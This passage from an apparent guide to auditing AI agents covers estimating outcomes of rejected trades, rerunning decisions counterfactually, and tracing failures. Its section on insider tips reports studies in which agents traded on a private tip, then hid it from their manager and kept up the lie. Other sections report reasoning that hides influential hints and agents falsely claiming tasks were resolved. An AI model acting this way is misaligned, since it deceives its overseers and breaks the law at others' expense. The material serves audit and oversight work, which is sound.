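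### Estimating outcomes that have no market price

Some outcomes exist only if the action takes place. No price list shows how a very large order in a thinly traded share would have filled, or how a customer would have reacted to a refund that a customer-service agent declined to give. An auditor can sometimes estimate the average outcome by giving extra weight to actions that were executed although they were unlikely to be. This is the inverse propensity estimator, in which the *propensity* is the probability that a candidate action is executed:

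V = (1/n) × Σ (Eᵢ / eᵢ) × Yᵢ

Here n is the number of candidates, including the rejected ones. Eᵢ is 1 if the agent executed candidate i and 0 if it did not, eᵢ is the probability, before the decision, that the agent would execute it, and Yᵢ is its outcome. V estimates the average outcome if the agent had executed every candidate. The weights work because Yᵢ enters the sum with probability eᵢ and is divided by eᵢ, so its expected contribution is eᵢ × Yᵢ / eᵢ = Yᵢ.

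Suppose an agent considers 200 trades of two types, 100 of each. It buys the first type with probability 0.8, and those trades gain $50 each. It buys the second type with probability 0.2, and those lose $100 each. The log of executed trades then contains about 80 gains and 20 losses, with an average gain of $20. The estimator gives

V = (1/200) × (80 × $50 / 0.8 − 20 × $100 / 0.2) = −$25

which is the true average over all 200 candidates. The agent's selection turned a losing set of trades into a profitable one, and this is visible only with the weights. To estimate the result of a different policy, such as a new prompt, the auditor multiplies each term by the probability that the new policy would execute that candidate.

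For this calculation, the log needs:

- every candidate, including the rejected ones, because n counts them all
- whether each candidate was executed
- the outcome of each executed candidate
- the probability of execution at the time of the decision, or enough saved material to estimate it
- the versions of the rules in force and any decisions by people, because these also affect whether a candidate is executed

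An agent normally outputs a decision without a probability, so the auditor has to estimate the probability. The auditor can resend the saved context of the model call that decided on B to the same model version many times, with the same settings, and count the buy decisions. If the model decides to buy in 30 of 200 repeats, the estimated probability is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%. If the agent had bought B, that trade would carry a weight of 1/0.15, or about 6.7. Rerunning the model with evidence removed or changed instead tests whether that evidence influenced the decision.

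Resampling has practical limits. The provider may have retired the model version, and the auditor may be unable to restore reasoning that the provider keeps encrypted. In some repeats, the model may request another document instead of deciding, so the auditor needs saved tool results to continue the run. The result also depends on where the repeats start. The agent read the filing about the lawsuit before deciding on B, so repeats that start earlier would include runs in which it never opens the filing, and would probably give a higher chance of buying.

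Small probabilities also cause problems. If the model buys in none of 200 repeats, its true probability of buying could be anywhere from zero to about 1.5%. A trade executed at a probability that low would get a weight of at least 67, so one lucky or unlucky purchase could dominate the estimate.

The method fails completely when a rule blocks every order of a given kind. The position limit stops every order above 300 shares, so the probability of execution is zero however strong the model's buy signal is. The formula would divide by zero, and the log contains no executed orders of this size to reweight. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the same gap in lending, where a reweighted sample of accepted borrowers still contains nobody from the groups that the lender always rejects. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) note in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*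 that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew.

An operator can learn about such orders by pricing them from market data, with the assumptions above, or by letting a few through at random. If the position limit allowed a random one in 20 orders of 301 to 400 shares, each executed order would have a weight of 20. Monedo learned about its rejected applicants this way, but made many bad loans in the process. A trading operator can run the experiment at lower cost with simulated money, although simulated orders do not show how a real one would move the market.

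The estimator also assumes that the log contains everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only under this kind of assumption and *strict overlap*, which rules out probabilities too close to zero. A model's decision comes close to meeting the first condition if the harness saved the full context, but a person's decision often does not. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of judges, whose decisions probably depend on private information that the recorded data do not fully capture.

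Kozodoi and colleagues found that reweighting helped little in practice. When they checked it against Monedo's randomly approved loans, it predicted the performance of scoring models about as well overall as ignoring the rejected applicants. A *doubly robust* estimator, which combines the weights with predicted outcomes, had larger errors on both measures for which they could calculate it. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of predicting outcomes for applicants whose repayment nobody had observed. Market prices make outcomes easier to predict for most rejected trades.

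### Five policies on one archive of forecasts

*Beyond Forecasting*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Wang, Wang and colleagues, shows what an archive of rejected trades makes possible. Their agent, Raven-Agent, trades on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy contracts on future events. A contract pays $1 if the chosen outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. A stake of s at price q therefore earns a profit of s × (1/q − 1) if the outcome occurs and is lost entirely if it does not.

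The agent estimates the probability p of an outcome and compares it with the price q. The difference, p − q, is its *edge*. Fixed rules outside the model then determine whether to trade. They reject a trade if, for example, the market data are out of date, the model's confidence is low, or the account already has too much at stake on the same event.

Wang and colleagues replayed the agent's archived forecasts and prices under five policies. Because every policy used the same forecasts, any difference in the results came from the choice of trades and stakes.

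| Policy | Trades | Total staked | Profit or loss | Return | 95% interval for the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-only: $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | $580 | −$62 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Edge-proportional: the same trades, with larger stakes for larger edges | 58 | $580 | −$322 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| Edge-filter: $10 wherever the edge exceeds 5 percentage points | 48 | $480 | −$45 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
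| Raven-Agent, fixed: $10 on every trade that passes the rules | 42 | $420 | −$20 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Raven-Agent, full: the same 42 trades, with the agent's own stakes | 42 | $820 | +$131 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The first and fourth rows show that the rules avoided a loss of $42 by rejecting 16 trades with stakes of $160. But the intervals for the two policies overlap almost completely, so 16 trades are too few to show that the rules help in general.

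Only the last policy made money, and it did so because of how it sized its stakes, since the same 42 trades lost money at $10 each. It stakes a quarter of the *Kelly bet*, which is ¼ × (p − q)/(1 − q) of the available money, within limits, where q is the price and p − q is the edge. The second policy also staked more on larger edges, but it did not first remove the trades that break the rules, and it lost heavily.

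The sample is small, and some bets had not been settled, so Wang and colleagues valued those at the market price on a fixed date. To enlarge the sample, they added 90 trades from an earlier deployment. The combined 132 trades returned 5.9% at fixed stakes, but the interval, −4.5% to +16.1%, includes zero. The earlier archive had kept only the selected trades, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison between selected and rejected trades.

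The newer archive, from 65 runs, kept counts for each stage:

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Market observations fetched | 264,859 |
| Observations left after filtering | 25,231 |
| Candidates saved | 844, from 222 different markets |
| Decisions recorded | 250 |
| Decisions to open a position | 59 |
| Decisions that could be executed | 44 |
| Trades matched to an actual purchase | 18 |

The five policies test only the last part of this selection, because they start from the decisions to open a position. To judge the agent's earlier choices, someone would also have to price the other candidates. The archive contains some of its reasons for those choices. In one run on March 20, 2026, the agent fetched 1,544 markets, kept 92, examined 12 and recommended three. It rejected a bet that Bitcoin would not fall to $55,000 because the contract already cost 93.7 cents, which left little to gain.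 It also rejected bets that oil would not reach $105 or $110, because they overlapped with its recommended bet that oil would not reach $100.

### Refused trades in a deployed agent

A deployed agent's archive also has to cover people's decisions. *AllPath* (Zhang, October 2026) describes an agent that has run since August on a paper account, which trades simulated money at live market prices. A fixed program watches prices during market hours and acts on the agent's trading rules. Each night, the agent reviews its day and may propose changes to those rules. After every trading day, the system publishes the trades and the review in a public journal.

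Between August 10 and September 28, the operator approved 11 of the 12 share orders submitted for approval and refused one. From August 11 to 27, the agent's proposed rule changes also needed approval, and the operator refused two of six. The two refused changes would have added purchases close to the current price after a share had risen. The operator believed the semiconductor industry moves in cycles and preferred to wait for lower prices.

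Neither proposal contained that reason, and the operator wrote it down only on September 12, about two to three weeks after the refusals. The inverse propensity estimator cannot handle this kind of private information, because no saved context would have let an auditor estimate how likely the operator was to refuse. The automatic checks had passed both proposals, so a log of blocked actions would not contain them.

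After that period, the system applied the agent's rule changes without waiting for approval. The agent added 19 rules this way, and the operator removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. Zhang notes that a removal does not prove the rule was wrong. An auditor who looks for human refusals only at the approval step would miss these removals.

AllPath's approval screen shows most of the data needed to calculate what refusing an order gained or lost: the price when a rule triggered the order, the current price and the estimated number of shares. Using one price or the other can reverse the result. In the software's demonstration data, a rule triggers an order for AMD shares at $154.62, but the price is $164.15 when the operator sees it. Suppose the operator refuses and the share later trades at $160. The refusal gave up a gain of $5.38 a share measured from the trigger price, but avoided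 a loss of $4.15 a share measured from the price at refusal. The second figure is the right one for judging the operator, because the approved order would have filled at about $164. The first also includes the effect of the delay between the trigger and the operator's decision.

A log can also show trades that never took place. In one incident, the broker returned a success message without an order number, and AllPath recorded the orders as submitted. Five rules that could each fire only once were marked as used, although the orders did not exist. The automatic checks missed this, and the operator found it by reading the journal. In another incident, four strategies stayed in draft status for days, so their stop-loss rules, which sell a share if its price falls too far, were inactive. If a price had fallen to one of those levels, the log would have shown no sale, even though nobody had decided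 against selling.

Zhang does not report the account's return because seven and a half weeks are too short to support a claim about performance. Outsiders can follow the account day by day in the public journal, but the counts of refusals and removals come from an unpublished internal ledger.

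## Telling data that was weighed from data that was missed

The record of the news call proves that the profit warning about company A was in the model's context when it wrote the order, but not whether the warning made the purchase less likely or had no effect. To find out, an auditor can look for signs of influence in the model's written reasoning, rerun the decision with one item changed, or compute scores from a model's probabilities.

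### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers test a model's written reasoning by asking it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as the user's own guess. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

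Young repeated the test on 498 questions with 12 open-weight models. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A model's final answer often leaves out hints that its reasoning mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of them, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. An operator who stored just the final answers would have lost the only mention of the hint in more than half of the cases. The paper counted mentions by keyword, so a mention doesn't necessarily mean the model acknowledged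 that the hint mattered.

A trading agent receives its news through tools, and models disclose less about information that arrives that way. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with clues to a person's preferences, such as their political leanings, placing the same text in either the user's message or a tool result. Among answers that followed the preference, the study measured how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Every model did this less often when the clue came from a tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

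Every model also stated its decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary spelled it out. Disclosure was lowest when the raw material came through tools, as news stories and company filings do. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Gema and colleagues did not test whether the clue had caused each answer, so some answers may have matched the preference by chance.

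An auditor therefore cannot conclude that the model missed the profit warning just because the model never mentioned it. A mention does not prove that the warning affected the decision either, since a model can describe a warning and then do what it would have done anyway. The hint experiments do not measure how often that happens.

As with Codex, operators cannot store the full reasoning of OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the hosted models do not provide it, although the company's downloadable gpt-oss models do. Customers of the hosted models can get summaries instead, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. *AI Gateway OpenAI Reasoning*, documentation from the cloud company Vercel updated in September 2026, still describes these summaries. A reply in the forum thread *O3 model in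 API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* says that OpenAI's o3 model is expected to omit them under some conditions, particularly when a request includes tools.

A summary of the agent's reasoning may leave out a warning that the full reasoning included. The log should therefore label each piece of reasoning as full, summarized or missing.

### Why a reason requested later is weaker

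Suppose the operator asks the agent the next morning why it bought A despite the profit warning. The model writes its answer from a context that now contains the warning, the purchase and the question. It can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a guessing game. Two open-weight models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, they gave different answers in different runs. Each model's text up to that question was the same in every run, so its state was also the same and could not have held a different choice each time. The models must therefore have made the choice when they answered the question.

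When the prompt assigned a secret choice, the models gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability in their later answers, so they could report a choice that existed. In other runs, Shkolnikov let the model pick an option and added the pick to the history. The model's later explanations supported whichever option it had picked.

A reason recorded before the order is better evidence than one recorded afterward, because it was part of the text the model used to produce the order and could have affected it. This is true even within a single reply. If the order comes first, the model has already committed to the trade when it starts to explain. The harness should request the reason first and save it with a timestamp. That reason can still omit something that mattered, as the hint experiments show.

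### Rerunning the purchase without the warning

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can establish a cause just by reading a finished transcript. A reader can see that the agent received a warning and then bought, but not what it would have done without the warning. To find out, the auditor has to restore the situation, change only the item in question, and run the agent again.

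For the purchase of A, the procedure has five steps:

1. Restore the full request for model call m6, which produced the order, with the same model version, settings and tool definitions.
2. Define the outcome before running anything. Here, it is whether the model orders any shares of A in its next reply. A request for more information counts as no order.
3. Run the unchanged request many times, as in the resampling of B, and count the purchases.
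4. Replace the profit warning with a neutral news item of the same length and run the request equally often. Keeping the length the same helps to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of a shorter context.
5. Compare the two purchase rates and calculate the uncertainty.

Suppose the model buys A in 124 of 200 runs with the warning and in 158 of 200 with the neutral item. The rates are 62% and 79%, so the warning lowered the chance of a purchase by 17 percentage points. With p₁ and p₀ for the rates with and without the warning, and n for the number of runs of each version, the approximate 95% interval is:

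(p₀ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

This gives 17 ± 8.8 points, or about 8 to 26. The model took the warning into account, although it bought the shares and never mentioned the warning. The result applies to the decision as a whole and cannot show what would have happened in the one run that led to the real purchase.

If the warning had no effect, the model may have missed it, or it may have read it and judged it unimportant. The auditor can try to tell which happened by putting a much stronger item in the same place, such as a report that A has filed for bankruptcy. The table shows three possible sets of invented results, each out of 200 runs.

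| Item in the context | Purchases if the warning carried weight | Purchases if the model read it but gave it little weight | Purchases if the model overlooked that item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit warning | 124 | 156 | 156 |
| Neutral item | 158 | 158 | 158 |
| Bankruptcy report | 6 | 12 | 154 |

The middle column suggests that the model reads items in that position and reacts to serious news, but gave this profit warning little weight, so the operator might change the instructions. In the last column, even a bankruptcy makes almost no difference, so the operator should look at how the harness presents the news. The test is not conclusive, because a model might notice the word "bankruptcy" and still miss a subtler warning.

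A small difference is also weak evidence that the warning had no effect. With 156 purchases against 158, the estimated reduction is 1 percentage point, but the interval runs from a 7-point increase to a 9-point reduction. The auditor would need about 1,440 runs of each version to narrow the margin to 3 points either way.

Studies often use far fewer runs per decision. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests each possible repair to a failed run by continuing the run five times after the repair and five times after the agent's original action. Five can be enough when results are averaged across many failures, but for a single trade, even a difference between five purchases out of five and two out of five could easily be chance.

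Where the rerun starts matters, as it did in the resampling of B. The profit warning was already in context at the previous model call, m5. If the model wrote at that step that A looked cheap despite the warning, deleting the news item before m6 would leave that remark in the history. A rerun from m6 therefore measures the direct effect of the news item on the final decision. To measure its whole effect, the auditor has to remove it before m5 and let the agent continue.

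### Withholding decisive records

*From Evidence to Action*, which presents the SafeActBench benchmark, applies the same idea to 43 cases in which the agent should take exactly one action. It makes one decisive record unavailable and compares the results with those from the original cases. The three model-harness pairings are DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek Harness, GLM-5.2 in ZCode and Qwen3.8-Flash in Qwen Code.

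Withholding the record made the agents 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points less likely to act, so the records did influence them. But when the record was withheld, the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of completed runs, without the evidence they needed. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied it. An auditor who checked only for that call would have passed almost all of these runs.

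The researchers then kept the record unavailable but had the person making the request say that it had already been checked and was satisfactory. This made the agents more cautious, as the number of runs with an action shows:

| Model and harness | Record withheld | Record withheld, requester vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 23 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 20 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
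| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 23 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

Agents responded more when a claim conflicted with the missing record than when the record was only missing. In another test, irrelevant records led agents to make 1.0 to 1.2 more information requests per run but did not clearly change how often they acted. A longer list of reads is therefore not evidence that the agent decided more carefully.

These are averages across cases, so they do not show how strongly a record influenced any one decision. To find that out for the purchase of A, an operator still has to rerun that purchase.

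### What can spoil a rerun

A restored state may look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Five copies restored from each saved state always matched each other, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the random number sequence that determined the failures. Saving that position removed all the differences.

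Copies can thus agree with each other and all be wrong. The auditor should compare an unchanged rerun with the original continuation before testing any change. A hosted model may give different replies to identical requests, in which case the auditor has to compare rates over many runs.

Auditors cannot rerun a decision, or resample it, once the model that made it is retired. OpenAI's developer documentation lists August 10, 2026 as the announced shutdown date for two chat models, versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3. An auditor examining a trade in December that one of them made in the spring could not rerun it. Using a newer model would show only how that model reacts to the profit warning. The operator can rerun important or suspicious decisions while the model is still available and keep the results. With an open-weight model, it can store the model itself.

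Reruns also need the saved tool results, because a live news search could return stories about A's later fall in price. If the model makes a tool call that has no saved result, the auditor has to stop that run and count it separately. Changing a tool's description also changes the test, because tool descriptions are part of the context.

Redundant evidence can completely hide an item's influence. Suppose another of the eight delivered items also reported A's lower earnings. If the auditor removes only the profit warning, or only the other item, the bad news is still in the model's input and the purchase rate may not change. The auditor might conclude that neither item mattered, although removing both would raise the rate from 62% to 79%.

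*Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten search results, reruns the agent from that step with the earlier history unchanged, and repeats this for every result at every search. This method can miss a result's influence when another result carries the same information, so the auditor also has to remove those results together.

### Scores computed from a model

Reruns take a lot of computation when there are many items to test. Testing each of the eight delivered news items 200 times, along with 200 unchanged runs, would take 1,800 model calls for one order. Attribution methods use less computation to estimate which parts of the context led to an action. Many of them measure how the probability of the recorded action changes when a piece of text is added or removed. The software can read that probability from the model without generating hundreds of replies.

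Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, apply this to agents in two stages. They first reveal the history one step at a time and calculate each step's gain:

gᵢ = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

A large positive gain means the step made the recorded action much more likely. The method then tests individual sentences within the highest-scoring steps. A sentence scores highly if removing it makes the action less likely and the sentence alone is enough to make the action likely.

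A profit warning would have a negative gain for a purchase. If it lowered the probability of the order from 0.79 to 0.62, the gain would be log(0.62/0.79), or about −0.24. A list of the most important reasons for the purchase would leave out the warning, although it mattered. To find data that the agent weighed but overrode, the auditor also has to look at the most negative gains.

Human annotators had also chosen the method's top-ranked sentence in 93.75% of tests, but Qian and colleagues used only eight runs, which they constructed for the purpose. The annotators marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the agent's action. Their agreement with the method shows that its results look reasonable, but not that those sentences caused the action.

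The calculation also needs the acting model's probabilities, which operators of hosted models often cannot get. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) uses small open-weight models as stand-ins. The auditor asks a specific question about an action, such as which policy it was based on or where a reservation number came from. The method ranks the earlier steps by how strongly they affect the small model's preference for the recorded action over an alternative, and by how relevant they are to the question.

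The test used 1,041 questions about runs with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The first three rows of the table use the same small model, Granite 3.3-2B.

| Method | Work per question | Correct source ranked first | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64 passes through the model with different parts of the context removed | 37.6% | 16.0 seconds |
| Leave-one-out | About 41 passes, each with one part removed | 32.5% | 12.9 seconds |
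| Stand-in method of Liu and colleagues | Two forward passes and one backward pass | 57.3% | 2.8 seconds |
| The same method with three small models | Combined rankings, with a further model call when they disagree | 64.5% | 7.4 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reads the run and names the source | 60.4% | 14.1 seconds |

The comparison favours the new method because ContextCite and leave-one-out did not receive the auditor's question. On another small model, Qwen3.5-2B, both ranked the correct source first more often than the new method did. Even the best result was wrong on more than a third of the questions.

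Liu and colleagues state that the method traces the visible basis of an action and does not identify causes inside the acting model. The small models did not make the decision. The benchmark also covers the sources of actions and failures, not the contrary evidence an agent disregarded, so the accuracy figures may not apply to ignored warnings. An auditor can use the rankings to choose which items to test with reruns.

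*LMLineage* (2026) proposes a method that needs even less computing power and runs on ordinary processors, outside the model. It matches each sentence the agent writes to the most similar passage in the inputs. This can trace a figure in a trading report back to a news story, but it cannot detect the influence of a profit warning if the agent's output contains no similar words.

### A trade on an insider tip, and a tip without a trade

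In a 2023 simulated trading experiment, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had GPT-4 act as an investment manager. As Shkolnikov describes it, the model received an insider tip, traded on it, and left the tip out of its report to a fictional manager. The trade and the report alone would have looked ordinary, but the stored message containing the tip revealed the omission.

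Later models behaved similarly. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models in a version of the same scenario, where the public advice was to hold and a private tip revealed a coming merger. The study varied the instructions and the pressure on the agent, with 100 runs for each combination. Agents working alone traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and in 90.8% of those they hid or misrepresented its role in their report. When the manager asked directly, 96.5% of the agents that had misreported kept up the deception. Teams of three agents traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs.

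Written reasoning can also expose such a trade. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B wrote privately that it had acted on insider information, then told the manager that its algorithms had identified the opportunity. An operator who received only a summary of the reasoning might not see the admission.

Shkolnikov questions whether the 2023 result shows the model's own intention to deceive, since the prompt supplied the role, the pressure and the opportunity. He tested two newer open-weight models in the same setting and asked them whether they had received non-public information. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for a false denial was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher for Qwen 3.6 27B. With negatively phrased questions, the effect was only 8 points and 1 point. The chance to mislead someone influenced the answers, but the experiment could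 not establish where the strategy came from. An auditor can use the stored tip to prove that a report was false without settling that question.

An agent's log alone can't prove that a tip caused a trade, because the agent might have bought the share anyway. Only a rerun without the tip can test that.

The reverse case is a record that shows a tip but no trade on it. This was the outcome in the other 64.6% of the single-agent runs in Onyame and colleagues' experiment. The agent may have recognized that it must not use the tip, followed the public advice to hold, or overlooked the tip altogether. Suppose an auditor finds one such run and reruns the decision 200 times with the tip and 200 times without it:

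| Purchases with the tip | Purchases without the tip | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 200 | 140 of 200 | The tip stopped a purchase that the agent would probably have made |
| 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 | The agent had little reason to buy, and the tip made no detectable difference |
| 70 of 200 | 4 of 200 | The tip made a purchase much more likely, but the agent happened not to buy in this run |

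The log looks the same in all three cases. In the third, the operator's agent often trades on inside information, but this run contains no trade to investigate.

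## Tracing a failure back through the record

An auditor can use a rerun to test whether one item influenced one decision, but first has to find the decision and the item worth testing. A run may contain hundreds of model calls, and in the study of 95 failed runs, the error usually occurred long before the damage became visible. The auditor therefore starts from the damage and works backwards.

### Investigating the purchase of A

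For the purchase of A in the invented trading run, the investigation has five steps:

1. **Fix the harmful outcome before reading the run.** Here it is the order for 200 shares at 14:42:30, which the agent placed within a day of a profit warning and without a person's approval. The later $800 loss is a poor starting point, because a share can fall after a sound decision.
2. **Walk back to the first wrong belief.** The order came from model call m6. Suppose the model wrote in the previous call, m5, that the recent news on A was favourable, and had written nothing about A before that. The error then entered at m5, and m6 only acted on it.
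3. **List the evidence in the context at that point.** According to the news record, the input to m5 contained eight news items, including the full profit warning. The four items that the harness held back do not belong on the list, even if one of them was also bad news about A.
4. **Find where the evidence was dropped.** The warning is in the raw output, the delivered output and the inputs to m5 and m6. It is missing from the text the model wrote in both calls, so it was lost between the model's input and its output.
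5. **Test rival explanations.** The table lists four.

| Possible cause | What would point to it | What the invented record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The warning is missing from the raw output, or has the wrong date or company | The warning is there; the auditor still has to compare its text with the published version |
| Harness | The harness cut or summarized the warning, or sent an order that no model call had produced | The full text was in both inputs, and m6 produced the order |
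| Instruction | The standing instructions tell the agent to disregard such news | The auditor has to read prompt version "trader-14" |
| Model | The warning was in the input, and no instruction explains the neglect | The remaining explanation if the instructions are sound |

If the "trader-14" instructions tell the agent to ignore news more than two hours old, the model may only have followed a bad instruction, because the warning was 2 hours and 36 minutes old when the search returned it. A different model might do the same. The auditor can check by rerunning m5 without that instruction. If the instructions contain no such rule, removal tests can help show whether the model overlooked the warning or gave it little weight.

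The auditor also has to ask why nothing stopped the order. The harness checked the position limit but apparently not the rule about profit warnings, which is a second fault, separate from the model's. Wang and colleagues found another, causally independent fault that also contributed to the failure in 34 of the 95 failed runs.

The same symptom can have different causes. The label "incorrect verification" fitted 44 of the 95 runs, but the errors in those runs had five kinds of origin, including invented facts, misread results and garbled hand-overs between agents. The right repair also depends on the origin. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so restoring the agent to an earlier state would only have repeated it.

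### What a final answer hides

An auditor who has only the agent's final answer cannot carry out most of these steps. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much a reviewer misses without the full record. A script handled refund requests correctly at a simulated customer-support desk. A program then copied these runs, changed one step in each copy and replayed them. This produced 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones in which the exact fault and its location were known.

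The main comparison used one language model with 14 billion parameters in two roles. The reply judge received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, while the step judge received the whole run and had to check every step. The last column of the table, which Mohammadi calls *paired discrimination*, is the share of faulty runs that the judge flagged minus the share of their clean originals that it flagged. A judge that flags both at the same rate scores zero, even if it flags every faulty run.

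| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply judge | 61.3% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Step judge | 85.7% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Step judge with a smaller model (8 billion parameters) | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Eight fixed rules, no language model | 66.7% | 0% | +0.60 |

Most of the reply judge's 61.3% does not reflect real fault detection. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the clean original. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged their originals just as often. In one type, which resembles unused evidence, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its reply gave the authorised one, so nobody could detect the fault from the reply. The step judge found the faults in all 200 runs.

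False alarms matter more when faults are rare. If 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of the reply judge's flags would be correct. The step judge raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 100 clean runs, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, 55% of its flags would be correct.

A judge with the full record may still fail to use it. In 50 runs, the program added an invented promise to the final reply, and the step judge flagged only 9 of them. In one run it passed, the reply said the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge's instructions also matter. In a later test, the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, and its paired discrimination on the 200 hidden faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

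Mohammadi also let the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 requests itself. The fixed rules and an outcome check flagged 13 runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The reply judge caught 11 of them but also flagged 18 of the 47 other runs. The step judge caught only 6. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and replied as if it had resolved the matter. A judge that reads the recorded steps can easily miss a step the agent never took, which is a serious weakness in an audit of what an agent did not do. The sample is small, and the same model was both agent and judge.

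### Naming the agent and step at fault

Most of the 95 failed runs come from Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that researchers use to test automated methods of tracing failures. In 126 of the 184, a manager agent assembled the team. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. For each run, human annotators named the responsible agent and the *decisive step*, meaning the one that would have prevented the failure if corrected. An automated method is scored on whether it names the same agent and step.

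Claude's annotations in the 95-run study give some idea of how closely a language model agrees with these labels on the decisive step. The step Claude marked as the origin of the error matched the labeled step exactly in 45% of 88 runs. It was within one step of the label in 66% of the short runs by automatically assembled teams, but in only 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs.

Claude was looking for the earliest error, not the decisive one, so these figures do not measure its accuracy. The origin it identified came before the labelled step in 37 runs, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and after it in 11. Wang and colleagues checked those 11 by hand. In most of them, the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and a different fault had caused the failure, so the human label can also be wrong about the cause.

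A single planted fault is much easier to locate than the errors in a real run. In five of the six fault types in Mohammadi's test, the agent had carried out the faulty step. The step judge detected 209 faults of these five types and identified the exact step for every one. But across all six types, it described the fault wrongly in 29% of its detections. Errors in real runs build on one another, so these results probably overstate what a judge can do in practice.

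Who&When also has a flaw that affects the scores of methods tested on it. While annotating the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues noticed many with the same strange ending, so they searched the raw text of all 184 runs for it. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. None of the other 126 runs ended this way.

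Human annotators blamed the orchestrator in 4 of those 25 runs and another agent, usually the web agent, in 21. That agent may have made a real mistake earlier, but the benchmark scored an answer that came from the harness. An automated method can therefore be marked correct for blaming the web agent when a refused request ended the run. An auditor of the purchase of A can avoid this misattribution by confirming that a model call produced the order.

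### Graphs that link claims to evidence

Walking backwards through a long log takes time. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe software that prepares the route in advance. It runs alongside an agent and arranges the session as a graph with three layers:

- **Trace Records** are the messages, tool calls and results. A program extracts them from the session's transcript without interpreting them, and keeps links to the original.
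- **Evidence Nodes** group related records, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots get nodes of their own.
- **Workflow Nodes** group Evidence Nodes into phases, such as inspecting the data or checking a result.

Six kinds of link connect the nodes: *frames*, *uses*, *produces*, *informs*, *checked by* and *supports*. A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report, follow its *supports* links to a table, and find the command that produced the table and the check that tested it.

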